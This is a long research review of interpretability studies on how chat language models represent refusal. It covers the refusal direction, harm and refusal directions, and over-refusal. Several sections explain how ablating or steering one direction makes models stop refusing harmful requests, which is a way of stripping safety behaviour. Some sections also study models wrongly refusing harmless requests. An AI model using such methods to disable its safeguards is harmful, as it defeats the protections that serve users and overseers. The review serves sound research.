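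The experiments also don't show whether the direction represents "this request is harmful" or "decline", because the two coincide in the prompts used to compute it. In either case, adding the direction should make a model refuse harmless requests, such as a question about yoga, and removing it should stop refusals, so counting refusals can't distinguish the two.

Gemma's stated reason for refusing, that machine learning can be used maliciously, fits the first reading slightly better, though a model trained to refuse on grounds of harm might give that kind of reason whenever it refuses. Arditi and colleagues' evidence from base models also points towards harm. Even before chat training, harmful prompts differ from harmless ones along the chat model's refusal direction. In Olmo 3, however, most of the direction formed during post-training.

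### A vector chosen for its effects

The researchers chose each vector because adding and removing it affected refusal, so seeing the same effect in the final tests is unsurprising. This doesn't invalidate the refusal counts, because those tests used requests that weren't used to choose the vector.

The refusal direction's effects are also unlikely to be due to chance. Reblitz-Richardson compared the refusal direction of Olmo 3 with five random directions of the same length. Removing the refusal direction at one layer changed half of the model's decisions on 100 harmful requests, while removing the random directions changed none. In an early version of the 2024 work, the team chose vectors only by how well removing them stopped refusals. Adding those vectors still caused refusals, which the selection method did not guarantee.

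The selection matters more for what the vector represents. The search found at least one mean difference that controls refusal among the many candidates for each model. This doesn't show that such differences represent refusal in general, or that the chosen one is special. In tests by Wang, Miehling and colleagues, several distinct directions controlled refusals of harmful requests about equally well. Arditi and colleagues accept much of this. They say their method for finding the direction relies on rules of thumb, and they describe the result as an "existence proof" that such a direction can be found.

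### Ablation acts everywhere at once

Directional ablation says little about where a model computes its refusals. Arditi and colleagues projected the direction out of the residual stream at every token position and twice in every layer, once before the attention block and once before the MLP block. For a prompt of 30 tokens in Llama-3 8B, that is

$$30 \times 32 \times 2 = 1{,}920$$

hidden states before the reply begins, and 64 more for each token of the reply. There is a good reason for doing this. Every block adds to the residual stream, so if the researchers removed the direction at only one layer, a later block could write it back. But when the model then stops refusing, any of those 1,920 states could be the one that mattered. One of the researchers has said that ablation matters only within a narrow range of layers. That narrows the search, but a range of layers still contains many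 heads and MLP blocks.

The outcome can also depend on how one removes the direction. One method eliminated refusals in Olmo 3 completely. When Reblitz-Richardson instead projected the same direction out of the output of a single layer, and tested the model on 100 harmful requests, it answered 17 that it had previously refused and refused 33 that it had previously answered. All the replies remained coherent.

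Those 33 new refusals are hard to reconcile with a simple account in which ablation switches refusal off. One possible explanation is that some requests have a negative component along the direction, so setting that component to zero raises it and pushes the model towards refusing. It is unknown whether this happened in Olmo 3, but the arithmetic shows why removing a direction does not always reduce its influence.

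### What else changes

If the direction carried only refusal, removing it should not affect other abilities. Arditi and colleagues tested this on standard benchmarks and found that general knowledge and arithmetic changed little in most models. But scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 5.9 points in all 13 models. Each drop is small, but noise would be unlikely to lower all 13 scores.

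The researchers point out that TruthfulQA's questions about conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation are close to the subject matter of refusals. On this view, the lower scores are part of the same change in behaviour, because a model that no longer avoids harmful content may also be less likely to avoid popular falsehoods.

The lower scores could also come from other information that overlaps with the refusal direction. Suppose another feature has the unit vector $f$, and let $c = f \cdot \hat{r}$ be its cosine with the refusal direction. If a state contains exactly $f$, reading the feature back after ablation gives

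$$f \cdot (f - c\,\hat{r}) = 1 - c^2$$

instead of 1. A feature at right angles to the refusal direction is unaffected, and one with a cosine of 0.3 loses 9% of its strength. In the two-dimensional example, a feature along $(1, 0)$ has a cosine of 0.6 and keeps only 64%. Since models seem to store more features than they have dimensions, some overlap of this kind is almost unavoidable.

Reblitz-Richardson found a clearer side effect in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the refusal direction lowered the model's accuracy on 48 questions of moral judgement from 75% to about 60%, whereas removing random directions of the same size left it near 75%. Removing the refusal direction at half strength lowered accuracy by about 8 points but did not change the refusal rate. In this model, then, moral judgement depends partly on the refusal direction and is more sensitive to its removal than refusal is. In Olmo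 3 and Qwen2.5, removing the refusal direction lowered accuracy no more than removing random directions did.

### What writes the direction, and what reads it

The 2024 paper doesn't explain how the words of a request produce the refusal signal, or how later layers turn that signal into "I cannot". The researchers started with these questions. They used activation patching and related methods to look for a refusal circuit, but found rough outlines of one and learned little from it. They turned to directions because features seemed a more promising way to describe refusal than individual attention heads.

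Later studies have identified some of the components that write the direction. In Olmo 3, Reblitz-Richardson attributed 11.7% of the attention heads' measured contribution to a single head, but it took 67 heads to reach 80%, and the MLP blocks contributed too. None of the ten most important heads simply copied a harm signal from the request. So the computation that produces the direction isn't simple, even if the direction itself is one-dimensional.

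*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues, 2026) used a coarser analysis, treating each attention or MLP block as a unit, and found more concentration. In four models, intervening on about a quarter to a half of the blocks before the layer where the direction was measured reproduced most of the effect of ablation. Intervening only on the remaining blocks had almost no effect in two of the models but still had some in the other two, which suggests that those two write the signal redundantly. The two studies are compatible because a single attention block contains dozens of heads.

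*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) examines a direction shared by refusals due to harm and refusals due to missing knowledge. Ablating the five attention heads most aligned with this direction weakened the signal more than ablating random heads did. According to the paper, this doesn't establish a complete circuit.

Cheng and colleagues added a refusal vector and traced how later layers processed it. About 10% of the connections between later components were enough to recover 85% of the vector's effect. An attention head's pattern determines which earlier tokens it draws on, and its values determine what it takes from them. Freezing every attention pattern as it was without the vector weakened the steering effect by about 9% on average, while freezing the values weakened it by 64%. The vector therefore acts mainly by changing what the heads pass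 on, and only slightly by changing which tokens they draw on. It also acts through the MLP blocks.

This is a good account of how a model responds to an added vector. During an ordinary refusal, however, the model builds up the signal gradually over many layers and mostly at particular tokens, so it might also rely on other connections. Nobody has yet connected the two halves of the process, from the words of a request to the direction and from the direction to the refusal.

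### A regularity that any explanation must fit

Despite these qualifications, the result is evidence about how models produce refusals. One vector, calculated from a few hundred prompts, controls refusals of requests about malware, fraud and disinformation. A model could have learned a separate mechanism for each category, because training scores only text. The same method worked on 13 models from four developers over a fortyfold range of sizes.

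Any account of refusal has to explain why refusal fails when the model loses one direction. If there is a separate circuit for each kind of harm, the natural explanation is that the circuits all converge on that direction. Anyone who proposes instead that refusal is spread evenly over thousands of dimensions must explain why changing one of them has so large an effect.

Besides showing that refusal can be controlled from outside, ablation provides evidence that the model normally uses this direction, or something overlapping with it, when it refuses harmful requests. Ablation removes a signal that the model itself produced while processing the request, and the model stops refusing. Addition alone could not provide this evidence, because it supplies a signal that the model had not produced.

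Removing a single direction does not always eliminate refusals. Reblitz-Richardson found that it eliminated refusals of harmful requests in Olmo 3 and Qwen2.5 but only halved them in Llama-3.1-8B. Wang, Miehling and colleagues suppressed refusals in the same Llama model with a single direction, but they intervened across more layers, so the difference may be due to the method rather than the model.

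The reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B is a clearer exception. A direction from the end of the prompt removed only 4% of its refusals. One from the last reasoning token removed none, and one averaged over all the reasoning tokens removed refusals only by making the replies incoherent. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in this model is spread across the reasoning, so no single direction acts as a bottleneck.

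## Does the model represent harm and refusal separately?

The refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found could represent harm, refusal or a mixture of the two. Zhao and colleagues argue that chat models represent harm and refusal separately. If they are right, a model can represent a request as harmless and still refuse it, and an explanation of refusal has to cover both how the model detects harm and how that detection leads to refusal.

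### Two token positions

Zhao and colleagues compared hidden states at the last token of the request and at the last token of the template, just before the reply. Because attention reaches back to all earlier tokens, both states can draw on the whole request. Any difference in what they represent therefore can't come from one having access to more of the request.

The study covered chat versions of Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2. At each position, the researchers averaged the states of refused harmful requests and of answered harmless requests. They then measured which average another state $h$ was closer to:

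$$s(h) = \cos(h,\ \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h,\ \mu_{\text{answered harmless}})$$

Suppose the average for refused harmful requests is $(1, 0)$ and the other average is $(0, 1)$. The state $(0.8,\ 0.6)$ then scores $0.8 - 0.6 = 0.2$, which is positive, so the state is closer to the refused harmful requests.

The informative requests are again the ones where harm and behaviour come apart. As Zhao and colleagues report, these requests tended to change sides between the two positions:

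| Request | Closer average at the last request token | Closer average at the last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Refused harmful | Answered harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Answered harmless | Refused harmful |

States at the end of the request therefore group by harm, and states at the end of the template group by whether the model is about to refuse. The researchers also checked the other template tokens and a few tokens near the end of the request. Both kinds of exception grouped by harm in all the models only at the last request token.

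Zhao and colleagues point out a weakness in this argument. A model might answer a harmful request because it misclassified the request as harmless. Its state at the last template token would then cluster with those of harmless requests even if that position represented only harm. Clustering can't rule this out, so they used an intervention.

### The reply inversion test

Zhao and colleagues first extracted a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. The harmfulness direction is the difference between the model's average states for harmful and harmless requests at the last request token, and the refusal direction comes from the last template token. In Llama-2, the cosine between them is only about 0.1. That alone doesn't show that they represent different properties, because a model can store the same property along different directions at different positions, as Llorente-Saguer found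 for harm.

Ordinary steering doesn't settle the matter either, because adding either vector makes a model refuse harmless requests.

The reply inversion test changes the task so that a vector for harm and a vector for refusal should produce different words. The prompt reads "User wants to make a cake. Could this user prompt cause harm?" and asks for "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. This reverses the words' usual roles, since "Certainly" normally opens a helpful reply and "No" a refusal.

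When asked whether a request about a cake is harmful, the unsteered model answers "No". Adding a vector that represents harm should change the answer to "Certainly", while adding one that represents refusal should leave it at "No". The test also works in reverse with a request to make a bomb, for which the unsteered answer is "Certainly".

| Request | Intervention | Prediction if the vector carries harm | Prediction if it carries refusal | Typical result |
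|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | Add harmfulness direction | Certainly | No | Certainly |
| Cake | Add refusal direction | Certainly | No | No |
| Bomb | Subtract harmfulness direction | No | Certainly | No |
| Bomb | Add refusal direction | Certainly | No | No |

In all four rows, the typical result is what you would expect from the vector's name. The second row is weak evidence by itself, because a vector that did nothing would also leave the answer at "No". The fourth row shows that the refusal direction does have an effect, since it changed "Certainly" to "No". It probably didn't do this by making a bomb seem harmless, because the same vector makes models refuse cake recipes. The harmfulness direction can't simply favour refusal words, because it produces refusals in ordinary conversation but the accepting word "Certainly" here.

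A later replication by Reblitz-Richardson found smaller effects. Adding a harm direction to Qwen2.5-14B reversed 33% of its answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, a first run reversed 23%. But in a run that matched the size of the added vector and included random directions for comparison, the harm direction reversed none of the answers and pushed them slightly towards "safe". The replication therefore supports a causal role for the harm direction in one of the two models.

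In the discussion on LessWrong, a commenter objected that "No" is an answer in this test, whereas a true refusal would decline to answer. Zhao and colleagues replied that "refusal direction" is a functional name for a vector that makes the model produce words that mean refusal, which vary with the context. They expect that without the two fixed answers, a steered model would sometimes ignore the added question and decline, and sometimes say something like "No". So the test separates harm from refusal wording, but it doesn't show that the refusal direction represents a decision to decline.

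A useful check would be to prompt the model to answer "A" if the request could cause harm and "B" if it couldn't. Because the letters are neutral, a harm vector should still change the answer, while a vector for refusal words shouldn't favour either one.

### Fifteen models that disagree

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) ran the most thorough test of the position result so far in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*. They scored states at both positions in 15 open models from four developers, using Zhao and colleagues' method and each model's own template.

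Comparing refused with answered harmful requests inside one model is not enough, because the refused ones tend to be more blatant. A score that measured only how harmful a request looks would separate the two groups without containing anything about the model's decision. Mishra and colleagues get around this by looking at requests on which two models, A and B, behave differently. Let $\pi_{AB}$ be the probability that a request A refused gets a higher score from A's hidden states than one A answered, counting only these disputed requests. Their statistic is

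$$\Pi_{AB} = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1$$

B answered every disputed request that A refused. If both models had the same score for each request, $\pi_{AB} = 0.7$ would mean $\pi_{BA} = 0.3$, and the statistic would be zero. If each model's score followed its own behaviour, the values might be 0.7 and 0.6, and the statistic would be 0.3.

| Median result | Last request token | Last template token |
|---|---|---|
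| Separating refused from answered harmful requests (AUROC) | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| The same, among requests that equally many other models refuse | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Disagreement statistic $\Pi$ | 0.04 | 0.23 |

For comparison, the model's own probability of opening with a refusal word reaches 0.45 on the disagreement statistic. The state at the end of the request is thus largely independent of the individual model's decision, while the state at the end of the template varies with it. This confirms the position result and makes it unlikely to be specific to one template. The result may still not hold for models that reason before answering, because their last prompt token comes before the reasoning.

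The separation is weakest for harmless requests. In 6 of the 15 models, including Llama-3-8B, the state at the last request token differed between harmless requests that the model refused and equally contentious ones that it answered. These models apparently begin to move towards some mistaken refusals before the template starts. This is evidence against a strict version of the claim that a model "knows" by the end of the request that it is harmless and refuses anyway.

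Zhao and colleagues describe a state's closeness to the harmful or harmless average as the model's "belief" about harm. Mishra and colleagues' results suggest a more modest description. They tested 2,248 requests whose wording suggests the wrong class, such as harmless instructions with a violent-sounding word added. The closeness score at the last request token ranked harmful requests above harmless ones with a median AUROC of only 0.62. A classifier that counts words and short phrases scored 0.75, but it had more training data, 4,000 examples. With the same examples, the closeness score reached only 0.65.

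The state contains more information about harm than the score captures. A linear probe of the state, trained on those 4,000 examples, reached 0.81, but a probe of a general-purpose sentence encoder's output did about as well, at 0.79. So the state at the end of the request contains information about harm that word counts miss, but any good summary of the text would also contain most of it.

Punctuation may also distort the closeness score, which uses AdvBench among its harmful examples and Alpaca among its harmless ones. The two datasets differ in whether their requests end with a full stop, and that difference appears at the last token of the request. The reply inversion test is less vulnerable to this objection, because there is no obvious reason why a vector for full stops would change an answer about whether a cake could cause harm.

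### How the directions diverge

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the angle between the two directions at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The directions were most similar around layer 12 of 32 and moved apart in the late layers, especially layers 20 to 28. This fits Mishra and colleagues' finding that the template state is as independent of the model's decision as the request state in the first 40% of layers. The template state begins to follow the decision at 40–50% depth, which is roughly layers 13 to 16 in a 32-layer model.

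A plausible reading is that both positions carry similar information about the request until the middle of the network, and later layers then build the decision at the template tokens. The separation between harm and refusal would then depend on depth as well as position, which would refine the original claim.

Chua and colleagues also followed the two directions into the reply, averaging states over its first 32 tokens. With $\bar{h}$ for the mean state of each kind of reply, their directions before scaling are

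$$v_{\text{harm}} = \bar{h}_{\text{harmful reply}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless reply}}, \qquad v_{\text{refusal}} = \bar{h}_{\text{refusal}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmful reply}}$$

This design is better than the one for the prompt, which derives both directions from the same two sets of requests and changes only the position. Here the harm direction comes from comparing two kinds of answer, so refusal cancels out. The refusal direction comes from comparing two kinds of reply to harmful requests, so the harm in the request cancels out.

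At layer 27, the harm directions from the prompt and the reply were aligned with each other, as were the two refusal directions, but harm and refusal were nearly perpendicular. This largely addresses the concern about comparing different positions, because a change of position alone would also have separated the matching pairs. At layer 12, however, all four directions lay along a single axis. Chua and colleagues found the same overall structure in five model families.

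They also found that when a disguised request left little trace of harm in the prompt, a harm signal could still appear while the model wrote the reply. They interpret this as the model recognising what it is producing. A simpler explanation is that the model's states reflect the harmful text it has already written, much as the reply's refusal direction may partly reflect the words of an apology.

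*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found the two signals in different layers of a multilingual mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. Harmful and harmless requests were easiest to tell apart at layer 9. The change in the hidden state that accompanies refusal grew from a length of 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. Unlike in Llama-3.1-8B, this change was close to perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer, with a cosine that never exceeded 0.10.

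The cosine between the harm and refusal directions depends heavily on which prompts and token positions researchers use to build them, so a cosine reported without those details means little. In GPT-OSS-20B, Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine of 0.16 between a harm direction taken at the end of the request and a refusal direction taken at a later token. The cosine was 0.977, after rescaling the states, when both directions came from the end of the request and from overlapping sets of prompts.

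The state at the last template token evidently retains what the request was about, even if the coming reply mostly determines where that state lies relative to the two averages. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) trained a linear classifier on this state to identify ten categories of harm, using only harmful prompts. It reached an average AUROC of 0.937, against 0.497 with shuffled labels. Much of this may reflect topic vocabulary, since the score was already 0.903 at the first layer.

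### Harmless requests that models refuse

Over-refusal lets us study refusal without harm. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B ordinary tasks on alarming text, such as analysing the sentiment of "How to kill a person?". They computed an over-refusal direction by subtracting the average state for answered harmless prompts from the average for refused harmless prompts. They computed a harmful-refusal direction by subtracting the same baseline from the average for refused harmful prompts. The cosine between the two directions was 0.41 at layer 17.

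We can use this figure to estimate what the harmful-refusal direction contains. Suppose again that harm shifts a state by $a$ and a coming refusal shifts it by $b$. The over-refusal direction is then $b$, and the harmful-refusal direction is $a + b$. If $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular,

$$\frac{|b|}{\sqrt{|a|^2 + |b|^2}} = 0.41 \quad\Rightarrow\quad |a| \approx 2.2\,|b|$$

On these assumptions, most of the harmful-refusal direction would come from harm or from other differences between the harmful and harmless prompts. Refusing itself would account for less than half of the direction's length. The calculation is rough because there may be no single $b$. Maskey and colleagues found that over-refusal directions vary from task to task.

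Harmful refusal and over-refusal have different directions, but these are not independent. Ablating the harmful-refusal direction reduced refusals of harmful prompts from 65% to 20% and over-refusals from 55% to 25%. Steering with a separate direction for each task eliminated over-refusals but also lowered refusals of harmful prompts to 30%.

One of Maskey and colleagues' findings seems to contradict the clustering result. At layer 12, over-refused prompts were grouped with answered prompts for the same task, such as translation, and not with refused harmful prompts. Layer 12 may be too early, since template states in other models begin to follow the decision just after that depth. The prompts also differ much more by task than by outcome, which a score that compares only two averages would not show. The evidence on over-refusal is limited in any case, since the main dataset has 48 refused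 prompts from two tasks.

A training experiment is consistent with the idea that models represent harm and refusal separately. *Refuse without Refusal* splits the refusals used in safety training into a stock refusal statement and a rationale that explains the problem. Training on the rationales alone reduced false refusals and preserved safety. Stock refusals may teach a model to link risky-looking words directly to refusal wording, while rationales may teach it to base its reply on why a request is harmful. This explanation is a guess, because the experiment measured the model's behaviour and not its internals.

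### Does recognising harm cause refusal?

Researchers agree less about how the two representations are connected. Zhao and colleagues produced refusals by adding the harmfulness direction, as expected if recognising harm normally leads to refusing. By contrast, *Knowing without Acting* (2026) reports that strongly amplifying a harm-recognition direction made models interpret ambiguous inputs as toxic but did not increase refusals. Similarly, in the multilingual model, a signal added along the harm direction at layer 10 disappeared before the output.

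The disagreement may partly be about what counts as harm. A model can treat a passage as toxic without treating the user's request as one to decline, and the ambiguous inputs contained no forbidden requests. Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction may also contain a small refusal component, because its harmful examples were mostly requests that models refuse. With a cosine of 0.1, adding a vector of length 20 along the harmfulness direction also adds 2 along the refusal direction, which might be enough to affect the result. Repeating the steering with that component removed would show whether it was responsible.

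Training history offers some evidence that a model represents harm before it has fully learned to refuse. *harmfulness directions in olmo* reports that harm directions from late in pretraining modestly affect the finished chat model in the expected way when added to it, and that directions from any stage of post-training have much stronger effects.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) separates the ability to write harmful content from the ability to recognise it by removing weights instead of adding vectors. When the first ability was impaired, the model could still detect and explain harm, but it began to refuse some prompts that only asked it to detect or explain harm.

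## Is there one refusal mechanism or several?

A model may open with the same words whether it is refusing to write a defamatory article or to transcribe a recording that nobody attached. One computation could produce both refusals, or each could have its own. Arditi and colleagues found a single refusal direction, which suggests one computation, but they extracted it only from harmful and harmless requests. Maskey and colleagues conclude that one global direction is enough for refusals of harmful requests, but that over-refusal involves more dimensions.

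Finding several directions that all control refusal has three possible explanations. The model might have one refusal mechanism that researchers can influence through many directions. It might have several mechanisms with different triggers and a shared output stage that produces the refusal. Or the search for directions might create vectors that change the model's replies but play no part in ordinary refusals.

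A single direction can use many coordinates, as the vector $(0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0.5)$ does. *Refusal Steering* (2025) found that the length of a refusal vector in an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model is spread over many coordinates, and took this as a sign that refusal is distributed. This finding doesn't show that refusal has several dimensions. Evidence for that has to come from vectors that point in different directions and all control refusal.

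### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for such vectors in seven chat models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 families. Instead of averaging hidden states, they used gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, to find vectors with the desired effect on replies. They then extended the search from single vectors to whole regions in which every direction controls refusal. These regions are cones:

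$$\mathcal{R}_N = \{\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N \;:\; \lambda_i \geq 0\} \setminus \{0\}$$

Here $b_1, \dots, b_N$ are unit vectors at right angles. With $b_1 = (1, 0)$ and $b_2 = (0, 1)$, the cone is the quarter of the plane where neither coordinate is negative. It contains $(2, 1)$ but not $(2, -1)$. The definition excludes negative multiples because subtracting a refusal direction should make refusal less likely.

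To test a cone, the researchers sampled 256 directions from it and ablated each one. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models, but as the number of dimensions grew, more of the sampled directions had little effect. Gemma 2 2B did much worse at five dimensions, and larger Qwen models supported cones with more dimensions than smaller Qwen models did.

A single mechanism could also produce a cone. Suppose refusal depends only on a state's component along $w = (0.71,\ 0.71)$, which runs through the middle of the two-dimensional cone. Adding either $b_1$ or $b_2$ increases this component, so both will look like refusal directions. Ablating either one works less well because it removes only part of the component. For example, the state $(3, 3)$ has a component of 4.2 along $w$, and removing $b_1$ leaves $(0, 3)$, with a component of 2.1. In an $N$-dimensional cone with edges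 arranged evenly around $w$, ablating one edge removes only $1/N$ of the component.

Under this simple model, adding a direction should work better than ablating one, a cone should be weakest at its edges, and larger cones should be weaker than smaller ones. Wollschläger and colleagues report all three patterns. Their cones therefore don't require five mechanisms, although several of unequal strength could produce the same results.

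### Right angles and independence

If two directions $r$ and $v$ are at right angles, ablating $v$ leaves a state's component along $r$ unchanged:

$$r \cdot \big(x - (v \cdot x)\,v\big) = r \cdot x$$

This holds only at the layer where the ablation happens, because the next block takes the altered state as input. Suppose a state has a component of 3 along $v$ and 1 along $r$, and a later MLP block adds twice the $v$ component to $r$. The component along $r$ normally rises to $1 + 2 \times 3 = 7$, but it stays at 1 if $v$ has been ablated.

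Wollschläger and colleagues searched for a refusal direction orthogonal to the usual difference-in-means direction and tracked both through the layers on 128 harmful prompts. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ meet it over a set of layers if, at every layer $l$ in the set,

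$$\cos\big(x^{(l)}, \lambda\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\setminus \mu}, \lambda\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\big(x^{(l)}, \mu\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\setminus \lambda}, \mu\big)$$

where $x^{(l)}_{\setminus \mu}$ is the state when $\mu$ has been ablated at that layer and all earlier ones. In words, ablating one direction must not change how strongly the model expresses the other. The search enforced this approximately, over the first 90% of layers.

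Several directions in each model came close to this standard, and ablating them still reduced refusals much more than ablating random vectors did. Each new direction tended to be weaker than the ones before. Results varied so much between runs that the researchers trained five candidates for each direction and kept the best.

Wollschläger and colleagues also ablated several independent directions together in Gemma 2 2B. Refusals fell further with each direction added, and ablating four or more had a larger effect than ablating the difference-in-means direction alone. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not produce a similar gain. They conclude that the independent directions belong to distinct mechanisms.

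That conclusion goes further than the test allows. Representational independence shows that neither direction feeds into the other, but both could feed into something else. Similarly, the buttons at a house's front and back doors can ring the same bell, even though disconnecting one doesn't affect the other. The additive effect is also consistent with a single signal. In the two-dimensional example, ablating $b_1$ removes half the signal and ablating $b_2$ removes the other half, whereas ablating several near-copies of one vector removes little more than ablating that vector alone.

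Another limit, which Wollschläger and colleagues point out, is that they optimised every direction towards the same target replies. They had generated these replies with the difference-in-means direction, so the search favoured new directions that reproduced its effects. The search was unlikely to find mechanisms for kinds of refusal that the original direction doesn't induce, such as declining a vague question.

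### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues put together 11 sets of prompts, each for a different reason a model might refuse. The sets included hate speech, help with crimes, professional advice, incomplete questions, requests beyond a model's abilities and harmless requests that sound dangerous. For each set, they computed a difference-in-means direction from 32 prompts that call for a refusal and 32 harmless ones.

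In Gemma-2 9B, the directions for 11 kinds of refusal typically had pairwise cosines of 0.4 to 0.6. The lowest was −0.06, between incomplete questions and over-refusal, and the highest was 0.92, between hate speech and help with crimes. Directions computed from different samples of the same kind had cosines of 0.97 to 0.99, so sampling noise does not explain the differences between kinds. The 11 directions fell into two groups, one for harmful or sensitive content and one for requests that are incomplete, unanswerable or beyond the model's abilities.

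Two directions can have a cosine of 0.5 without any refusal being involved, so that figure doesn't by itself show that two kinds of refusal are half alike. Joad and colleagues measured ten of the 11 directions from a shared pool of harmless prompts. Suppose the averages for two kinds of prompt, such as prompts about cooking and prompts about chess, are as far from each other as each is from the harmless average. The three averages then form an equilateral triangle, so the two directions from the harmless average are 60 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.5.

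The researchers then added each direction to the hidden states and counted refusals on 100 prompts that call for a refusal and 100 harmless ones. The table shows four of the directions in Gemma, with the share of prompts correctly refused first and the share of harmless prompts refused second.

| Direction added | Strength 10 | Strength 60 | Strength 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with crimes | 95% / 22% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
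| Professional advice | 94% / 29% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Requests beyond its abilities | 89% / 22% | 95% / 69% | 99% / 96% |
| Incomplete questions | 94% / 20% | 94% / 47% | 98% / 88% |

Joad and colleagues describe all 11 directions as one shared control knob, because refusals and over-refusals rise together whichever direction they add. At the strengths used for the main comparison, accuracy was between 47.5% and 53.5% for every direction in all three models. A model that refuses every prompt scores $(100 + 0)/200 = 50\%$, so the strong steering had overridden the models' ability to tell prompts they should refuse from prompts they should answer. Directions with quite different effects would still look alike at these strengths, because the refusal rate cannot go above 100%.

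The directions are easier to tell apart at moderate strength. At strength 60, the direction for crimes made Gemma refuse every harmless prompt, while the one for incomplete questions made it refuse fewer than half. In Qwen-7B-Chat, the direction for incomplete questions barely controlled refusal, leaving both refusal rates near 50% even at the main strength. Results at low strengths are harder to interpret. Joad and colleagues assembled the test set so that an unsteered model should refuse half of each group, yet Gemma at strength 10 refused only 20–29% of the harmless prompts. Steering towards refusal should not lower that rate, so the unsteered rate was probably below 50%.

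The choice of direction also affects the reasons a model gives for refusing. When the direction for incomplete questions was applied to Gemma on harmful requests, 76% of its replies treated the request as unclear. With the direction for requests beyond the model's abilities, every reply cited the model's limitations. The effect was weaker in Llama-3 8B, where safety was the most common reason under nine of the 11 directions.

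Each kind of refusal has its own typical subjects, so topic could explain these differences. To check, Joad and colleagues rewrote prompts to invite a different kind of refusal on the same subject, then rebuilt the directions. Turning safety prompts into requests beyond the model's abilities raised the number of refusals citing its limitations from 6 to 26 out of 50. The other five rewrites changed the count by between −3 and +7. They conclude that the directions mainly track the reason for refusing, but only one of the six tests gives much support for this conclusion.

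### What survives when a direction is removed

If all 11 kinds of refusal depended on one signal, removing that signal should stop them all. Joad and colleagues report that ablating a safety-derived direction in Gemma largely eliminated safety refusals but left 34–45% of the refusals of incomplete, unanswerable or unsupported requests. They take the remaining refusals as a sign that further components are involved.

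Another comparison in the same paper seems to contradict the first half of this result. Ablating the direction computed from WildGuardMix, a general safety dataset, stopped only 1.8% of refusals in Gemma, 14.1% in Llama and 12.5% in Qwen. In Gemma, none of the 11 directions stopped more than 14.1%. The paper's claim therefore holds for one particular safety-derived direction, not for safety directions in general.

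The comparison also includes a direction that the paper describes as a mixture of all 11 kinds, which stopped 87% of refusals in Qwen, 70% in Llama and 81% in Gemma. Joad and colleagues take this as evidence of a shared core. But in the paper's appendix, mixtures sampled evenly from all 11 kinds stopped only 27–46% of refusals on average. The 87% figure for Qwen matches the result for a direction built from WildGuardMix alone, and the Llama and Gemma figures match the best runs of a more selective mixture.

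Adding a vector can thus make a model refuse nearly everything, even when removing the same vector has almost no effect. If a vector has a cosine of 0.5 with the refusal signal, adding a large enough multiple of it will push the model over any threshold, but ablating it leaves $1 - 0.5^2 = 75\%$ of the signal. Other components may also compensate when one is removed. The low figures are therefore compatible with a single mechanism that most of the 11 directions only partly capture.

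The refusals that remain are better evidence for more than one mechanism. The selective mixture stopped 96% of content-policy refusals in Gemma on average, but only 35% of the others. However, some of the remaining refusals may not depend on a refusal mechanism at all. A model asked to transcribe a missing recording may point out the problem for the same reason it answers any other question correctly.

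### A shared core and a specialised tail

Joad and colleagues also looked for the shared part with sparse autoencoders. For each kind of refusal, they ranked the dictionary's 16,384 features by how much more often they were active on refused prompts than on answered harmless ones, and kept the top 1,000. They describe a small core of features common to all 11 lists, about 5% of the dictionary, and a longer tail of features that appear on only one or a few lists. For example, some features in the tail respond to harassment and others to requests to transcribe audio.

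The core is smaller than the paper states. The paper reports 893 features shared by all 11 lists at layer 20, but its pairwise comparison shows that two of the lists share only 767, so the core can contain no more than 767. Even that number may be inflated. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* used a dictionary of about the same size at layer 20 of the same model, with about 91 features active per token. If fewer than 1,000 features differ between refused and answered prompts, features with zero difference will fill the remaining places, and they may be the same features in every list.

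A feature can appear in all 11 lists without representing one thing, which also complicates the idea of a common core. GPT-4 labelled one shared feature as commissioned harmful messages when it saw examples from all the datasets, but as a request in an unsupported medium when it saw examples of requests beyond the model's abilities. Steering with averages of just ten top features raised refusals, and random features had much weaker effects, so the lists contain something relevant to refusal, but the size of their overlap is doubtful.

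### Refusing for lack of knowledge

Comparisons between kinds of refusal are hard to interpret when the prompts also differ in subject and wording. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* deals with this through 213 matched sets of four prompts. In one example, all four ask for a phone number:

| Reason to refuse | The model should refuse | The model should answer |
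|---|---|---|
| Lack of knowledge | A character in a novel that doesn't exist | The Library of Congress |
| Safety | A named neighbour in the user's building | The building's management office |

The researchers used chat versions of Llama-3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma-2 9B, plus a copy of each that they had trained further on both kinds of refusal. They kept a set of four prompts only if all six models refused the two they should refuse and answered the other two. For each reason for refusing, they averaged the difference in hidden state between the refused prompt and its answered partner. The cosine similarity between the two averages was 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike. Two newer models gave similar results.

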